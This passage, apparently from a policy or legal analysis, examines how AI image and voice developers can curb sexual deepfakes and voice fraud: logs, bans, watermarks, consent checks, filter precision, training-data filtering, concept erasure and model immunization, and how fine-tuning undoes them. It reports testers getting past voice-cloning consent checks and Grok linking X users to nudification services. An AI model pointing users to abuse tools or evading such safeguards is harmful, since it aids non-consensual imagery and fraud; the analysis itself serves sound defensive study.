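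Logs let the company connect a user's attempts. If they record a fingerprint of each upload, the company can spot a user who keeps returning to one photograph, as Jane Doe 4's stepfather allegedly did. An account that uploads photographs of forty different women in an evening is also suspicious, even if each request is ambiguous. For its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI combined automated searches for such patterns with human review. It notified users it had penalised and gave them a chance to respond (OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, 2025).

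Closing an account works only if it is hard to open another, so the usefulness of a ban depends largely on what the developer requires at sign-up. A banned user who needed only an email address may be back in five minutes, while one who had to supply a payment card at least needs a different card.

Watermarks help people identify a picture after it has left the service. OpenAI uses two kinds for Images 2.5. The first is a signed record of the file's origin in C2PA, a common industry format. This record is attached to the file but is lost if an app or website saves a copy without it. The second, Google DeepMind's SynthID, hides a pattern in the picture itself. Videos downloaded from Sora also carried a visible moving mark.

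None of these prevents the user from making the picture. A mark may also do little to help a teenager whose classmates are sharing a fake nude, because they may already know it is fake. Marks are more useful for finding out who was responsible. An investigator needs both the watermark, which identifies the product, and the company's log, which identifies the account. In the Tennessee case, a surviving mark might have shown sooner whose model made the images.

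### What the file cannot show

OpenAI acknowledged in the Sora 2 card that some forms of misuse "are more contextual, and require additional information to be appropriately evaluated". The table lists that information for each of the three harms.

| Harm | What software can judge from the file | What the company must learn elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Sexual content, and whether the person looks like a child | The person's real age, if she looks close to 18 |
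| Sexual images of adults | Nudity, and whether the source looks like a photograph of a real person | Whether that person agreed |
| Voice fraud | The words, and whether the voice resembles a known speaker | Whether the speaker agreed, who will hear the recording, and what they will believe |

A child's consent would not make a sexual picture acceptable, so a developer can refuse any sexual picture of someone who looks like a child without checking anything else. It will misjudge the age of some people in their late teens, but it can mistake fewer children for adults by treating doubtful cases as children, as OpenAI did.

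For adults, a developer can refuse to make a sexual picture from any photograph of a real person. Software can detect both nudity and the use of a photograph as a source. The drawback is that people can't make such pictures of themselves, but the company doesn't have to investigate whether the person in the photograph consented.

The Sora 2 results suggest that such rules work. When OpenAI tested its output checks on sexual content that used a real person's likeness, they blocked 98.4% of what they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 2.4% of acceptable material. The figures for sexual content without a real likeness were slightly worse, at 96.0% and 3.8%. The category that seems to depend on consent was therefore no harder to police, presumably because the checks had to detect nudity and not determine whether anyone had consented.

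OpenAI also collected consent in advance. At launch, Sora 2 blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameo, which let them control the use of their likeness. With a record of who has opted in, software can check whether a person has given permission, which it could not determine from their face alone.

A broad rule is harder to write for pictures that are degrading but not explicit. Much of the Grok output in January showed people in bikinis, and a swimwear shop may have a good reason to ask for the same kind of picture. The developer can better tell these requests apart with information from outside the file, such as whether the user is replying to somebody else's post, as in most requests to Grok on X.

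There is no equivalent rule for fraud, because a company can't refuse every script that mentions money or an accident. A scriptwriter could write the same line that a scammer uses. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to the US Senate for the testing organisation Consumer Reports, a Florida woman recalls a voice just like her grandson's telling her, "Gramie, I've been in an accident."

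Lui and Miglionico point out that social media platforms often decide whether to remove a deepfake by judging intent, which is highly subjective. A platform can at least see the caption, the audience and the replies, while the company that generated the recording usually has only the script and the account's history.

### How rare abuse produces false alarms

Even a good filter can block more lawful requests than abusive ones. For example, a service might receive 10 million requests, of which 10,000 (0.1%) are abusive. If its filter catches 95% of the abuse and wrongly flags 1% of lawful requests, it blocks 9,500 abusive requests and misses 500. It also blocks 99,900 of the 9,990,000 lawful requests. The filter's *precision*, the share of its blocks that are correct, is therefore 9,500 out of 109,400, or about 9%.

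Catching more abuse would barely raise the filter's precision, which would still be about 9% if it caught 99% of abusive requests. Cutting the original filter's false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of lawful requests would raise precision to about 49%. The mix of customers matters as much as the filter. On a nudification site where nine in ten requests are abusive, more than 99% of the requests the original filter flagged would be abusive.

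A false-alarm rate of 1% is realistic. OpenAI's 2025 system wrongly refused 0.7% of acceptable requests in a test that resembled ordinary use, and far more in a harder test. The company's age classifier also produces false alarms. In a test where more than a quarter of the images showed children, 80% of its "child" labels were correct. If only one upload in twenty showed a child, the same error rates would make about two thirds of those labels wrong.

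A company can improve precision by sending flagged requests to a slower and better check. Suppose the second check confirms 90% of the correct flags in the example and only 5% of the wrong ones. The service would then make 8,550 correct blocks and 4,995 wrong ones, a precision of 63%, but it would miss 1,450 abusive requests instead of 500. By contrast, either of OpenAI's two layers can block a request, so together they catch more abuse but also refuse more lawful work.

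How much precision a company needs depends on what it does after a flag. If the filter refuses a harmless picture, the user can usually rephrase the request in a minute. Losing an account is worse, and being reported to the authorities as a suspected child abuser is far worse. It makes sense to reserve reports and bans for strong evidence, such as a confirmed hash match, and to use uncertain classifiers mainly to refuse individual pictures. A legal duty that ignored this difference could do a lot of damage, especially if the company were liable for missed abuse but not for its mistakes about innocent customers.

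### Checking who agreed to a voice clone

Voice-cloning companies can check consent when a customer submits a recording of the voice, before the customer generates any speech. The weakest check is a box the customer ticks to confirm he has permission. It may help the company in a later dispute, but it gives no evidence that the speaker agreed.

A company can require a recorded consent statement, in which the person whose voice the customer wants to clone reads aloud a short text the company supplies. Descript and Veed transcribe the recording to check that the words match, according to Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent*. An old interview or a video from social media won't contain the required text, so a customer can't pass this check with public recordings alone.

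Transcription shows that somebody read the statement, but the company also needs to know that the reader is the person in the sample. *Speaker matching* turns each recording into a list of numbers describing the voice, treats the two lists as vectors and measures how closely they point in the same direction. A common measure multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds the results and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. Real systems use far longer lists, but for (3, 4) and (4, 3) the score is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match.

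The company then has to choose a threshold. A high one will reject some honest customers who have a cold or a bad microphone, while a low one may accept the speaker's brother or a good mimic. Even a perfect match proves little unless the company can also tell live speech from synthetic speech, which is getting harder as cloning improves.

Matching is easier when the list of permitted voices is short. OpenAI limited GPT-4o's voice feature to preset voices, which it had created with actors. A classifier checked the output for any other voice, and in the company's own tests it caught every meaningful deviation, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures*. A company that sells voice cloning can't use this approach, because its customers pay to add new voices.

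Blocklists of public figures use the same kind of comparison in reverse and reject a sample that resembles a listed voice. They protect only the people on the list, which is unlikely to include private individuals. For *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group behind one of the Grok counts, made 40 attempts with each of six popular tools to produce false statements in the voices of eight politicians. ElevenLabs blocked all 25 attempts involving the five American and British politicians but none of the 15 involving the three from the European Union, 14 of which produced convincing fakes.

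Audio watermarks are small changes to the sound that a listener doesn't notice but a detector can find. They are useful for recordings that circulate online, where a journalist or a platform can test the file. They are less useful for scam calls, because the victim seldom has a recording and a phone line can degrade the mark by compressing the sound and cutting the higher frequencies. Somebody would have to run the detector during the call to warn the victim in time, which a phone company could do but the developer could not.

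### How the voice companies did in tests

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, from March 2025, is the best-known assessment of these controls. The organisation chose six companies with free or cheap products and a range of safeguards, and tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio. Brookman reports that this was easy with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which all relied on customers' statements that they had the right to use the voice.

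Resemble AI required a recording made in real time, but the testers got past that easily, according to NBC Miami. Descript's consent statement was the only safeguard that worked reasonably well, but Descript was also one of four companies that asked for no more than a name or an email address to open an account. Only ElevenLabs and Resemble AI charged for a clone, at $5 for ElevenLabs and $1 for Resemble AI. So none of the six companies had both a consent check that worked fairly well and a payment that could help investigators trace the customer.

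The organisation's results show that a better check was commercially possible, since Descript already offered one free of charge. They don't measure how common weak safeguards are in the market, because the organisation picked the six partly for their differences.

Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports that ElevenLabs replied with a longer list of protections, including customer screening, a spoken challenge, and a blocklist covering hundreds of public figures. These did not stop the testers from cloning a private person's voice, though they may work in other cases.

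Consent statements did less well in the 2024 test of politicians' voices. Three of the tools, including Descript, required one, and determined researchers still made convincing fakes with them in 99 of 120 attempts. The other 21 failed because the result sounded wrong, and the consent check blocked none. A casual user might have given up, so the requirement may still deter a teenager with a grudge more than it deters an organised fraudster.

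Law students at UCLA later tested Speechify's free and paid products for Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), addressed to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general in July. By then Speechify asked customers to read out a script as well as tick a box. The students found that it accepted a recording that did not match the script, so the added step looked like a consent check but did not work as one. Speechify also let them clone Joe Biden's voice and have it repeat the message of a 2024 robocall that told New Hampshire voters to stay at home.

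The complaint is an advocacy document about one company, but its tests were simple and other people could repeat them. The students also entered scripts from known scams, and Speechify read them all aloud without a warning. In one, a frightened grandchild asked for $5,000 in bail, and in another, a boss needed gift cards. A reliable consent check would make both scams harder, because they depend on a voice the victim knows. Other scripts, such as a demand for an unpaid parcel fee and a call from the tax office, would work in any of Speechify's stock voices, so only a check on the words or the customer could have stopped them.

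## What a developer can still stop after releasing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights no longer sees any requests, so it has to do all its gatekeeping before release. It decides once which images to train on, what to remove from the trained model, whether to publish the file, and on what terms. If it chooses badly, it can fix the mistake only in a later version, and everyone who downloaded the earlier one still has it.

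Anyone can also fine-tune the published weights, so a developer needs to know how well a safeguard works at release and how much of it remains after fine-tuning, including fine-tuning by people who aren't trying to remove it.

### Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as a hosted service, and Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion that August. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI reported that it filtered sexual images out of DALL-E 2's training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names, checked the output and suspended suspicious users. Researchers later got some explicit pictures out of the model, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual fakes of particular people.

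Stability AI had a licence, a user agreement, a beta test and a classifier that blocked sexual output. People who downloaded the model could easily switch the classifier off. The training data, an enormous collection of web pictures called LAION-5B, contained pornography and child sexual abuse material. In September a technique called DreamBooth let users teach the model what a particular person looked like from a handful of photographs, and hobbyists soon released interfaces that needed no technical skill and versions of the model trained on pornography.

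Kamachee and colleagues blame the combination of pornographic training data, open weights and weak safeguards. Comparing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 2 can't show which factor mattered most, because the two models differed in all three. Later experiments have tested some of the factors separately.

### Filtering the training data

In *No Safe Dose* (2026), Friedrich, Helff and colleagues trained the same image model several times on up to about 8 million pictures, varying only the size of the collection and the share of pictures that a safety classifier had marked as unsafe. The unsafe label covered nine categories, including nudity, violence and weapons. Each model then produced 10,000 pictures, 9,000 of them from prompts written to elicit unsafe results. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image models.

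A model trained on no unsafe pictures still produced them 16.6% of the time when prompted for them. The figure rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training pictures were unsafe, the original share in the collection, and to 26.4% when 9.6% were. Ordinary prompts led to unsafe pictures only about 1% of the time in every version. Filtering therefore made little difference to ordinary users, but it made the model somewhat less useful to people trying to get unsafe pictures. It did not measurably reduce picture quality.

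The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, 20.6% of the output was unsafe when the collection had about 8 million pictures, and 26.2% when it had 1 million.

The remaining 16.6% is harder to eliminate, probably because a model can combine things it learned from harmless pictures. A stricter filter that discarded every picture flagged by any of four classifiers, about 15% of the collection, lowered the unsafe share only to 13.6%. Replacing the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers, with one designed for safety lowered it more, to 9.6%.

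Further training undid much of the benefit of filtering. The model trained without unsafe pictures was then fine-tuned on a small set of entirely safe photographs, and its unsafe share rose by 8.7 percentage points, more than twice the 4 points that filtering had cut. Some of that rise may come from the switch to real photographs, because the original training pictures were synthetic and a filtered model trained on real ones from the start had an unsafe share of 23.1%.

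### Filtering out children

A model that has learned what children look like and what adult sexual images look like may combine the two to generate child sexual abuse material, even if known abuse images were removed from its training data. Thorn, the child-protection organisation, therefore recommends removing depictions of children from training sets that include adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow its recommendations.

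In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested how well pictures of children can be filtered out of training data. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the pictures with children but wrongly flagged 35% of those without. In a collection of billions of pictures, it would still miss millions that show children.

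The researchers then trained models with Stable Diffusion's design on two smaller collections, with and without the filter. They could not legally or ethically test for abuse imagery, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, and asked people to judge the results. They measured difficulty as the number of attempts a user needs for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, this is the smallest *n* for which 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ is at least 0.95. When one attempt in four succeeds, *n* is 11.

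With simple prompts, the filtered models needed 12 attempts on the smaller collection and 9 on the larger, which takes only a few minutes. The children in their pictures did look older, about 15 on average, compared with 7 or 8 for the unfiltered models.

Less than an hour of fine-tuning removed most of the difference. One filtered model then needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other needed no more. The average apparent age fell to about 11 and 10. When the researchers adapted models to depict particular child actors, they found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models. This result is the most relevant to cases like the one in Tennessee, where the victims were real and the offender already had their photographs.

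Even a perfect filter on the training data would not have solved the problem, because fine-tuning can add what the filter kept out. To simulate such a filter, the researchers chose a Pokémon character that first appeared after an early version of Stable Diffusion was trained, so the training data could not have included it. They could not get the model to draw the character by prompting. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses.

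Creţu and colleagues conclude that child filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. The second claim is slightly too strong, because the fine-tuned models still generated somewhat older children, but the difference would not stop a determined offender. The experiment was limited because it used portraits with glasses, which differ from abuse images in many ways, and training collections far smaller than a commercial developer's. The researchers expect filtering to do worse at commercial scale, since more pictures of children would slip through.

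Filtering every picture of a person out of the training data might work better. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model trained this way, whose makers could not prompt it to draw people. But few people want an image generator with that limitation, and the result doesn't show whether fine-tuning could remove it.

### Removing what a model has already learned

*Concept erasure* is a cheaper alternative to retraining a large model on cleaner data. It alters a finished model so that it stops responding to a particular idea, such as nudity. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, including their own, SHACE. They then fine-tuned each model on four photographs of a dog, as someone might do to get pictures of a pet, and checked whether it generated nudity again.

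The table shows the share of prompts that produced nudity before and after the researchers trained a LoRA adapter on the dog. A computer optimised the hostile prompts to get around the erasure.

| Erasure method | Plain prompts, before | Plain prompts, after | Hostile prompts, before | Hostile prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% | 57% | 76% | 87% |
| UCE | 28% | 53% | 86% | 90% |
| FMN | 52% | 70% | 94% | 92% |
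| SPM | 44% | 52% | 92% | 95% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 25% | 12% | 77% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 38% | 40% |
| SHACE | 2% | 4% | 14% | 26% |

Co-Erasing shows most clearly why testing a model only on the day of release isn't enough. It looked nearly perfect until the researchers fine-tuned the model to teach it about a dog. The first four methods were weak against hostile prompts from the start. ResAlign and SHACE, which both take later fine-tuning into account, held up much better. SHACE leaves unchanged the parts of the model that fine-tuning tends to preserve, so that the erasure doesn't depend on them.

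The detector counted bare feet, armpits and bellies as well as breasts and genitals, so some of these pictures would be harmless. But four photographs of a dog are a mild test. Li, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that neither their method nor existing ones offer a general guarantee against someone deliberately retraining the model on the erased concept.

### Safeguards built to resist retraining

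*Model immunization* is meant to hinder users who deliberately fine-tune a released model for a harmful purpose. Before release, the developer simulates this fine-tuning and adjusts the weights until it works poorly. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) reports that its version resists malicious fine-tuning better than an earlier immunization method and an erasure method, and that the model can still draw safe subjects.

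Real attackers may not behave like the simulated one. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in four methods, not including GIFT. For the three methods designed for image generators, the researchers tested whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 could learn to imitate particular artists.

Their score compares an immunized model with an ordinary one after both have had the same fine-tuning. The score is 100 × (*U* − *P*) ÷ *U*, where *U* is how closely the ordinary model's pictures resemble the artist's and *P* is the same measure for the immunized model. If *U* is 0.80 and *P* is 0.64, the score is 20. A score of zero means immunization made no difference.

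When the fine-tuning matched what the designers had assumed, the method IMMA scored between 18 and 24 for five artists, and CLAMP between 18 and 40. When the researchers varied the conditions, the lowest score for each artist in their main tests ranged from −1.5 to 5.1 for IMMA and from 1.2 to 16.9 for CLAMP. A negative score means the immunized model learned the style better than the ordinary one. The average for MIMA, which protects against several styles at once, fell from 21 to −5. Immunizing the model with some of these changes in mind did not restore the protection.

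Even the original scores are modest, since a model that scores 20 still reaches four fifths of the ordinary model's resemblance. Artistic style is a substitute for nudity or a person's face, so the exact numbers may not apply to those. But a developer can't predict how strangers will train its model, and these methods worked well only when that prediction was right.

### Staged release, licences and withdrawal

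In a staged release, a developer runs the model as a hosted service for some months before publishing the weights, or first gives the weights to a limited group. It can then learn about misuse before it commits to a full release. This helps only if the developer looks for the right problems and is prepared to hold the model back. Stability AI ran a beta test in 2022, but Kamachee and colleagues found no report that the test had included attempts to make sexual fakes.

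Licence terms can forbid such fakes, but Kamachee and colleagues consider these terms effectively unenforceable for an open-weight model. The developer does not see users' requests, so it will seldom learn who has broken the terms. The terms may have some force against a business that can be identified and located, and a developer may also try to rely on them as a defence in court.

Withdrawing a model achieves little once other people have copies. Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from its original page on Hugging Face in August 2024. Louk cites an *IEEE Spectrum* article whose headline raises the question of whether child abuse imagery was the reason. A few months after the model disappeared, Hawkins found it elsewhere on Hugging Face with more than 3 million downloads a month. Kamachee and colleagues also found a website for archiving Civitai models where Civitai's moderators cannot remove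 them.

Louk allows that a developer might build in a kill switch, but it is hard to see how one would work in a file that runs on the user's own computer. The user could probably disable it, as Stable Diffusion's users disabled the classifier.

### Counting models of real people

The trade in derivatives shows how people use open weights, and *Deepfakes on Demand* has the most detailed count. Hawkins started with Civitai, where uploaders can attach searchable tags to their models. Models tagged "Celebrity" were almost all for making realistic pictures of an identifiable person. By December 2024 the tag covered 34,439 models, nearly all of the derivatives in the count, with about 430 downloads each on average. Four in five were LoRA adapters.

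Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women. Of the same 100, 46 depicted people in film or television, 25 musicians, 14 performers in pornography and 13 internet personalities. In the full set, more than 1,000 models had a tag referring to Instagram.

Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to be discreet, and the share of models intended for pornography is unknown. The rule applied mainly to pictures on the site, so an uploader who advertised a model with non-sexual examples could usually keep it there, regardless of what people made with it elsewhere.

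To find out which base models people used, Hawkins took a separate sample of 15,349 derivatives of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face. The sample left out models with few downloads, and the researchers labelled the rest by hand. About 2,080 were made to depict a real person, including 7% of the Stable Diffusion derivatives (810 of 10,991) and 29% of the Flux derivatives (1,271 of 4,358). The finding that 96% of such models target women comes from this group.

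Flux came out in August 2024. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped that month and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, the Flux models of real people in the sample had about 722,000 downloads on Civitai, nearly as many as the 759,000 for their Stable Diffusion counterparts, some of which had been available for much longer. Some of this may be because people switched from one base model to another, but the total number of new models per month also rose.

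These figures depend on uploaders' tags and descriptions, and they leave out models that people kept to themselves or traded privately.

### What the developer supplied and what the fine-tuner added

Neither the base developer nor the fine-tuner could easily have produced these pictures alone. An adapter trained on 20 photographs contains little beyond one person's appearance, and it can't generate an image without its base model. The base model supplies the bodies, skin, light and rooms, and the ability to combine them on request.

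An image model's ability to generate nudity can come from the developer's training data or from later fine-tuning. Early versions of Stable Diffusion had pornography in their training data. Even if a developer filters pornography out, someone else can restore the ability by fine-tuning the released model.

In an experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, removing the unsafe training pictures cut unsafe output from 20.6% to 16.6%, which gives a rough idea of how much a filter can change. About a fifth of the unsafe output depended on those pictures, but that fifth does not measure the developer's share of responsibility, because the developer also built the general ability behind the other four fifths.

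A percentage split isn't much use for gatekeeper liability, which depends on how much abuse a precaution would have prevented. By that measure, the developer's influence is much smaller than its contribution. Its model supplied almost everything in the picture except the face and perhaps the nudity, but no precaution in these tests, short of withholding the weights, would reliably have stopped a fine-tuner from adding both.

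Kamachee and colleagues argue that imperfect safeguards still reduce harm, because extra effort puts some people off. This is plausible for a teenager acting on impulse, but once one person has fine-tuned a model successfully, everyone else can use the result. All the celebrity models in Hawkins' count came from 2,804 accounts, with an average of about 5,300 downloads per account, and one account had uploaded 975 models. A barrier that stops ordinary users but not those uploaders will prevent little harm while websites distribute their models.

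Friction should matter more when an offender has to train a new adapter for each victim, such as a classmate for whom nobody has uploaded one. But undressing apps avoid that step because they alter a single photograph with a model that somebody has already adapted for nudity, and the same model works on every victim.

### How newer image models compare

Newer open image models are not safer on the whole. Friedrich and colleagues gave their test prompts to 17 of them, released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points a year. The trend had many exceptions. The correlation between release date and unsafe output was 0.58, where 1 would mean that each new model was worse than all the earlier ones.

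Hate and self-harm content rose most steeply, so the trend isn't mainly about nudity. The rise may partly reflect models getting better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Even so, the trend doesn't suggest that developers have used what they learned from Stable Diffusion to make open models harder to misuse.

Releasing a safer model would not stop people from using the old ones. Around the beginning of 2025, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was more than two years old and still had over twice as many monthly downloads on Hugging Face as the most popular version of Flux.

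Most of the misuse seems to depend on a few developers. Kamachee and colleagues found this again when they compared ten families of open video models in 2025. One family, Alibaba's Wan 2.x, accounted for 62% of the sexual models they found in searches of Civitai and its archive, compared with 41% of the non-sexual ones. This concentration is a good reason to pay attention to developers' decisions before release, even though their control ends once the model is out.

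### Open voice models

The developer of an open voice-cloning model has fewer useful decisions to make, because the model is meant to imitate speakers. An image model usually needs some alteration before it makes convincing sexual pictures of a private person, while a cloning model may need only a recording of the victim. In that case, the base developer has supplied nearly all of the capability, and there may be no fine-tuner to share the responsibility.

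Filtering the training data offers little protection against fraud. A developer can remove pornography from a collection of pictures, but a scam call consists of ordinary words in an ordinary voice. If the program adds a watermark in a separate step after generating the speech, a user who controls the program can skip that step. Training the model to produce marked speech directly would be harder to undo, but the mark would still have to survive fine-tuning.

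A more promising approach is to publish only part of the system. The developer could keep the component that analyses a speaker's recording on its own servers and publish the rest with a set of voices from actors who have agreed to their use. People could then generate speech in those voices on their own computers, but they would need the developer to add a new voice, and it could check for the speaker's consent first. Someone with enough skill might build a replacement for the missing component. The tests of image safeguards are a reason to expect attempts, though they don't show how difficult it would be for speech.

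## How much misuse would move to other suppliers

When a developer blocks an abusive request, the user may give up or may try another supplier. The value of a liability rule depends on how many do each, and a short formula keeps track of it:

Harmful outputs prevented = *M* × *s* × *b* × (1 − *r*)

*M* is the number of harmful outputs people would make in a year without the rule, and *s* is the share they would make with liable developers' products. The developers block a fraction *b* of that share. The leakage rate *r* is the share of blocked attempts that users complete through another supplier.

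Suppose, purely for illustration, that people would make 1,000,000 fakes a year, 60% of them through liable developers, and that these developers block 80% of those, or 480,000. With a leakage rate of 0.3, users make 144,000 of the blocked fakes elsewhere and the rule prevents 336,000. With a rate of 0.9, users make 432,000 elsewhere and the rule prevents only 48,000. The rule prevents seven times as many fakes at the lower rate, but developers pay for the same filter and lawful users face the same wrongful refusals in both cases.

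The leakage rate also depends on how many suppliers the rule covers. If it covers only one of five similar services, a blocked user can switch to any of the other four. He has to find something less convenient if it covers all five, so *r* should fall as *s* rises.

### When a moved fake does more harm

The formula counts fakes, so it overstates the harm prevented if the fakes that move become more harmful. If each moved fake does *k* times the harm of the original, the rule prevents the harm of *M* × *s* × *b* × (1 − *r* × *k*) original fakes, and it adds harm once *r* × *k* exceeds 1. The table uses the same 480,000 blocked fakes as the example.

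| Harm of a moved fake (*k*) | Net harm prevented at *r* = 0.3 | Net harm prevented at *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 408,000 | 264,000 |
| 1 | 336,000 | 48,000 |
| 1.5 | 264,000 | −168,000 |
| 4 | −96,000 | −1,248,000 |

At a leakage rate of 0.9, the rule increases total harm if the fakes that move to other suppliers become 12% more harmful. At a rate of 0.3, they would have to become more than three times as harmful.

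*k* probably exceeds 1 in some cases. An abuser who moves from a hosted service to a model on his own computer escapes the service's logs, bans and reports, which matters most for child abuse imagery. Nudification sites are also laxer than the services that refuse these requests. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British research organisation, found 163 such sites accessible in the UK in April 2026. Only two verified that visitors were adults, and 100 did not ask visitors whether they were.

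*k* can also be below 1. Grok's account on X posted its pictures publicly under the victim's own post, where she and her followers would see them, while a nudification site gives the picture to its customer, who may keep it to himself.

### What decides the leakage rate

The price and quality of the next-best tool, and the skill it requires, affect whether a blocked user switches to it or gives up. For still pictures of adults, the next-best tool is very easy to use. In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 181 websites that turn an uploaded photograph into a sexual image or video. Together they averaged about 40 million unique visitors a month, though people who used several sites may be counted more than once. The sites typically give away one to five pictures, then charge well under a dollar for each additional one.

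Running a model at home avoids those charges but requires a graphics card with enough memory. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports that the image generator Stable Diffusion XL needs 8 gigabytes, while the video generator Wan 2.1 needs 24, which many users don't have. Less misuse should therefore move to home computers for video than for images.

People who lack the skill to use an image model themselves can pay someone else to do the work. On Civitai, a model-hosting website, users can post paid requests called bounties. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) found that bounties involving adult content paid $6 on average, although few of these were for depictions of real people.

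Foreign suppliers raise the leakage rate if the liability rule can't be enforced against them. One of the busiest nudification sites has company registrations in England and Belize, and its terms of service are under Estonian law. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind Wan, is easier to find and has business abroad to lose, but a national law may still have less influence on its releases than on a domestic developer's.

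A new rule cannot recall models that people have already downloaded. These copies matter less where the technology is improving quickly, because an old model's output soon looks poor beside a new one's. Video is probably still improving that quickly, but for still nude images, a model from 2023 may remain good enough for years.

### The casual teenager and the organised fraudster

A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may act on impulse, with a phone and no payment card. If a chatbot refuses, he may lose interest, but he doesn't need to search long for another tool. A quarter of the visits to the ten busiest nudification sites came from ordinary search results, and YouTube links alone brought 1.8 million visits in three months. In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudification apps in Apple's and Google's app stores. By June the same searches no longer returned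 them, which makes the apps a little harder to find.

An organised fraudster has much more reason to persist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an audio clip that impersonates someone's voice to authorise a payment. If one such payment brings in $20,000, it is well worth spending an afternoon switching to another voice-cloning service. Four of the six companies in the Consumer Reports test took the customer's word that he had permission, so another supplier is probably not hard to find. A fraudster can also hire a human caller or send text messages instead. There is little direct evidence about where voice fraudsters go when a company shuts them out, but their incentives suggest a leakage rate close to 1 unless nearly every supplier checks consent.

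An average leakage rate for these groups should weight users by the number of fakes they planned to make. Suppose the 480,000 blocked fakes come from 30,000 casual users with ten each and 1,800 determined users with 100 each. If 20% of the casual users and 95% of the determined ones move elsewhere and make everything they had planned, only 24% of the users have moved, but they make 231,000 fakes, so the leakage rate is 48%. A survey that counted users would therefore suggest that the rule prevents 76% of the blocked fakes, when it prevents 52%.

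Real production is uneven too. Ghosh and colleagues found that the most active fifth of requesters posted about 56% of the bounties for fakes of real people. Cui and colleagues studied a section of the anonymous message board 4chan, where one person made 780 of the 24,105 fakes.

Counting fakes has its own bias because it treats every picture equally, and a prolific producer's 780th picture may do less damage than the only one a boy makes of a girl in his class. A court or legislature that cares mainly about the number of victims should give casual users more weight, which makes the rule look better.

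### What people did after X restricted Grok

The closest thing to a test of leakage from a hosted service came when X limited Grok in January 2026. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched X for posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. It found more than 428,000 between November and the start of April, most of them from the end of December to 11 January. It still found 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, when Grok appeared to have stopped complying.

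Most people evidently stopped asking, but the counts don't show whether they gave up or went elsewhere. The publicity was fading anyway, and some people may have moved to the separate Grok app, where xAI's limits were weaker. The visitor figures for nudification sites are averages for December to March, so they can't show whether those sites gained users in January.

Some people were looking for another supplier. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, Patane's report for the research company Graphika, describes X users replying to pictures of undressed women and asking Grok which app had made the pictures or which app was best. Grok's answers named nudification services and linked to their websites. Some of these users may have been advertising the services rather than looking for one. Either way, a developer can reduce the misuse that moves from its own model to other suppliers by making its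 chatbot refuse such questions, which would barely affect lawful users.

### How release choices shape which models people misuse

For open-weight models, the most relevant study is *Video Deepfake Abuse* (December 2025), in which Kamachee and colleagues examined whether people who make sexual videos favour particular models. They took the general-purpose video generators on Hugging Face that had more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month and grouped them into ten families. They then counted search results for each family on three general and three sexual Reddit forums, on Civitai, and on the site that archives Civitai's models.

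If people misuse a family only because it is popular, its share of the sexual results should be similar to its share of the rest. The table shows five of the ten families.

| Model family | Share of general Reddit results | Share of sexual Reddit results | Share of non-sexual models on Civitai and the archive | Share of sexual models there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 16% | 40% | 41% | 62% |
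| Stable Video Diffusion | 24% | 46% | 9% | 8% |
| HunyuanVideo | 9% | 6% | 24% | 16% |
| LTX-Video | 11% | 0.5% | 3% | 6% |
| Mochi 1 | 4% | 0.2% | 14% | 0.7% |

Mochi 1 stands out most because people adapted it often but almost never for sexual content. Wan skews toward sexual content on both measures. LTX-Video is hardly present on the sexual forums but over-represented among sexual models, so the method is fairly noisy. The method also uses sexual content in general as a stand-in for abuse of real people, which may follow a different pattern.

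Kamachee and colleagues argue that the developers' choices foreseeably produced these patterns. The video models alone are not enough evidence for that, because their developers disclosed so little. Alibaba's technical report on Wan has one sentence about filtering sexual material, and none of the ten developers' reports mentions a staged release or safeguards added after training.

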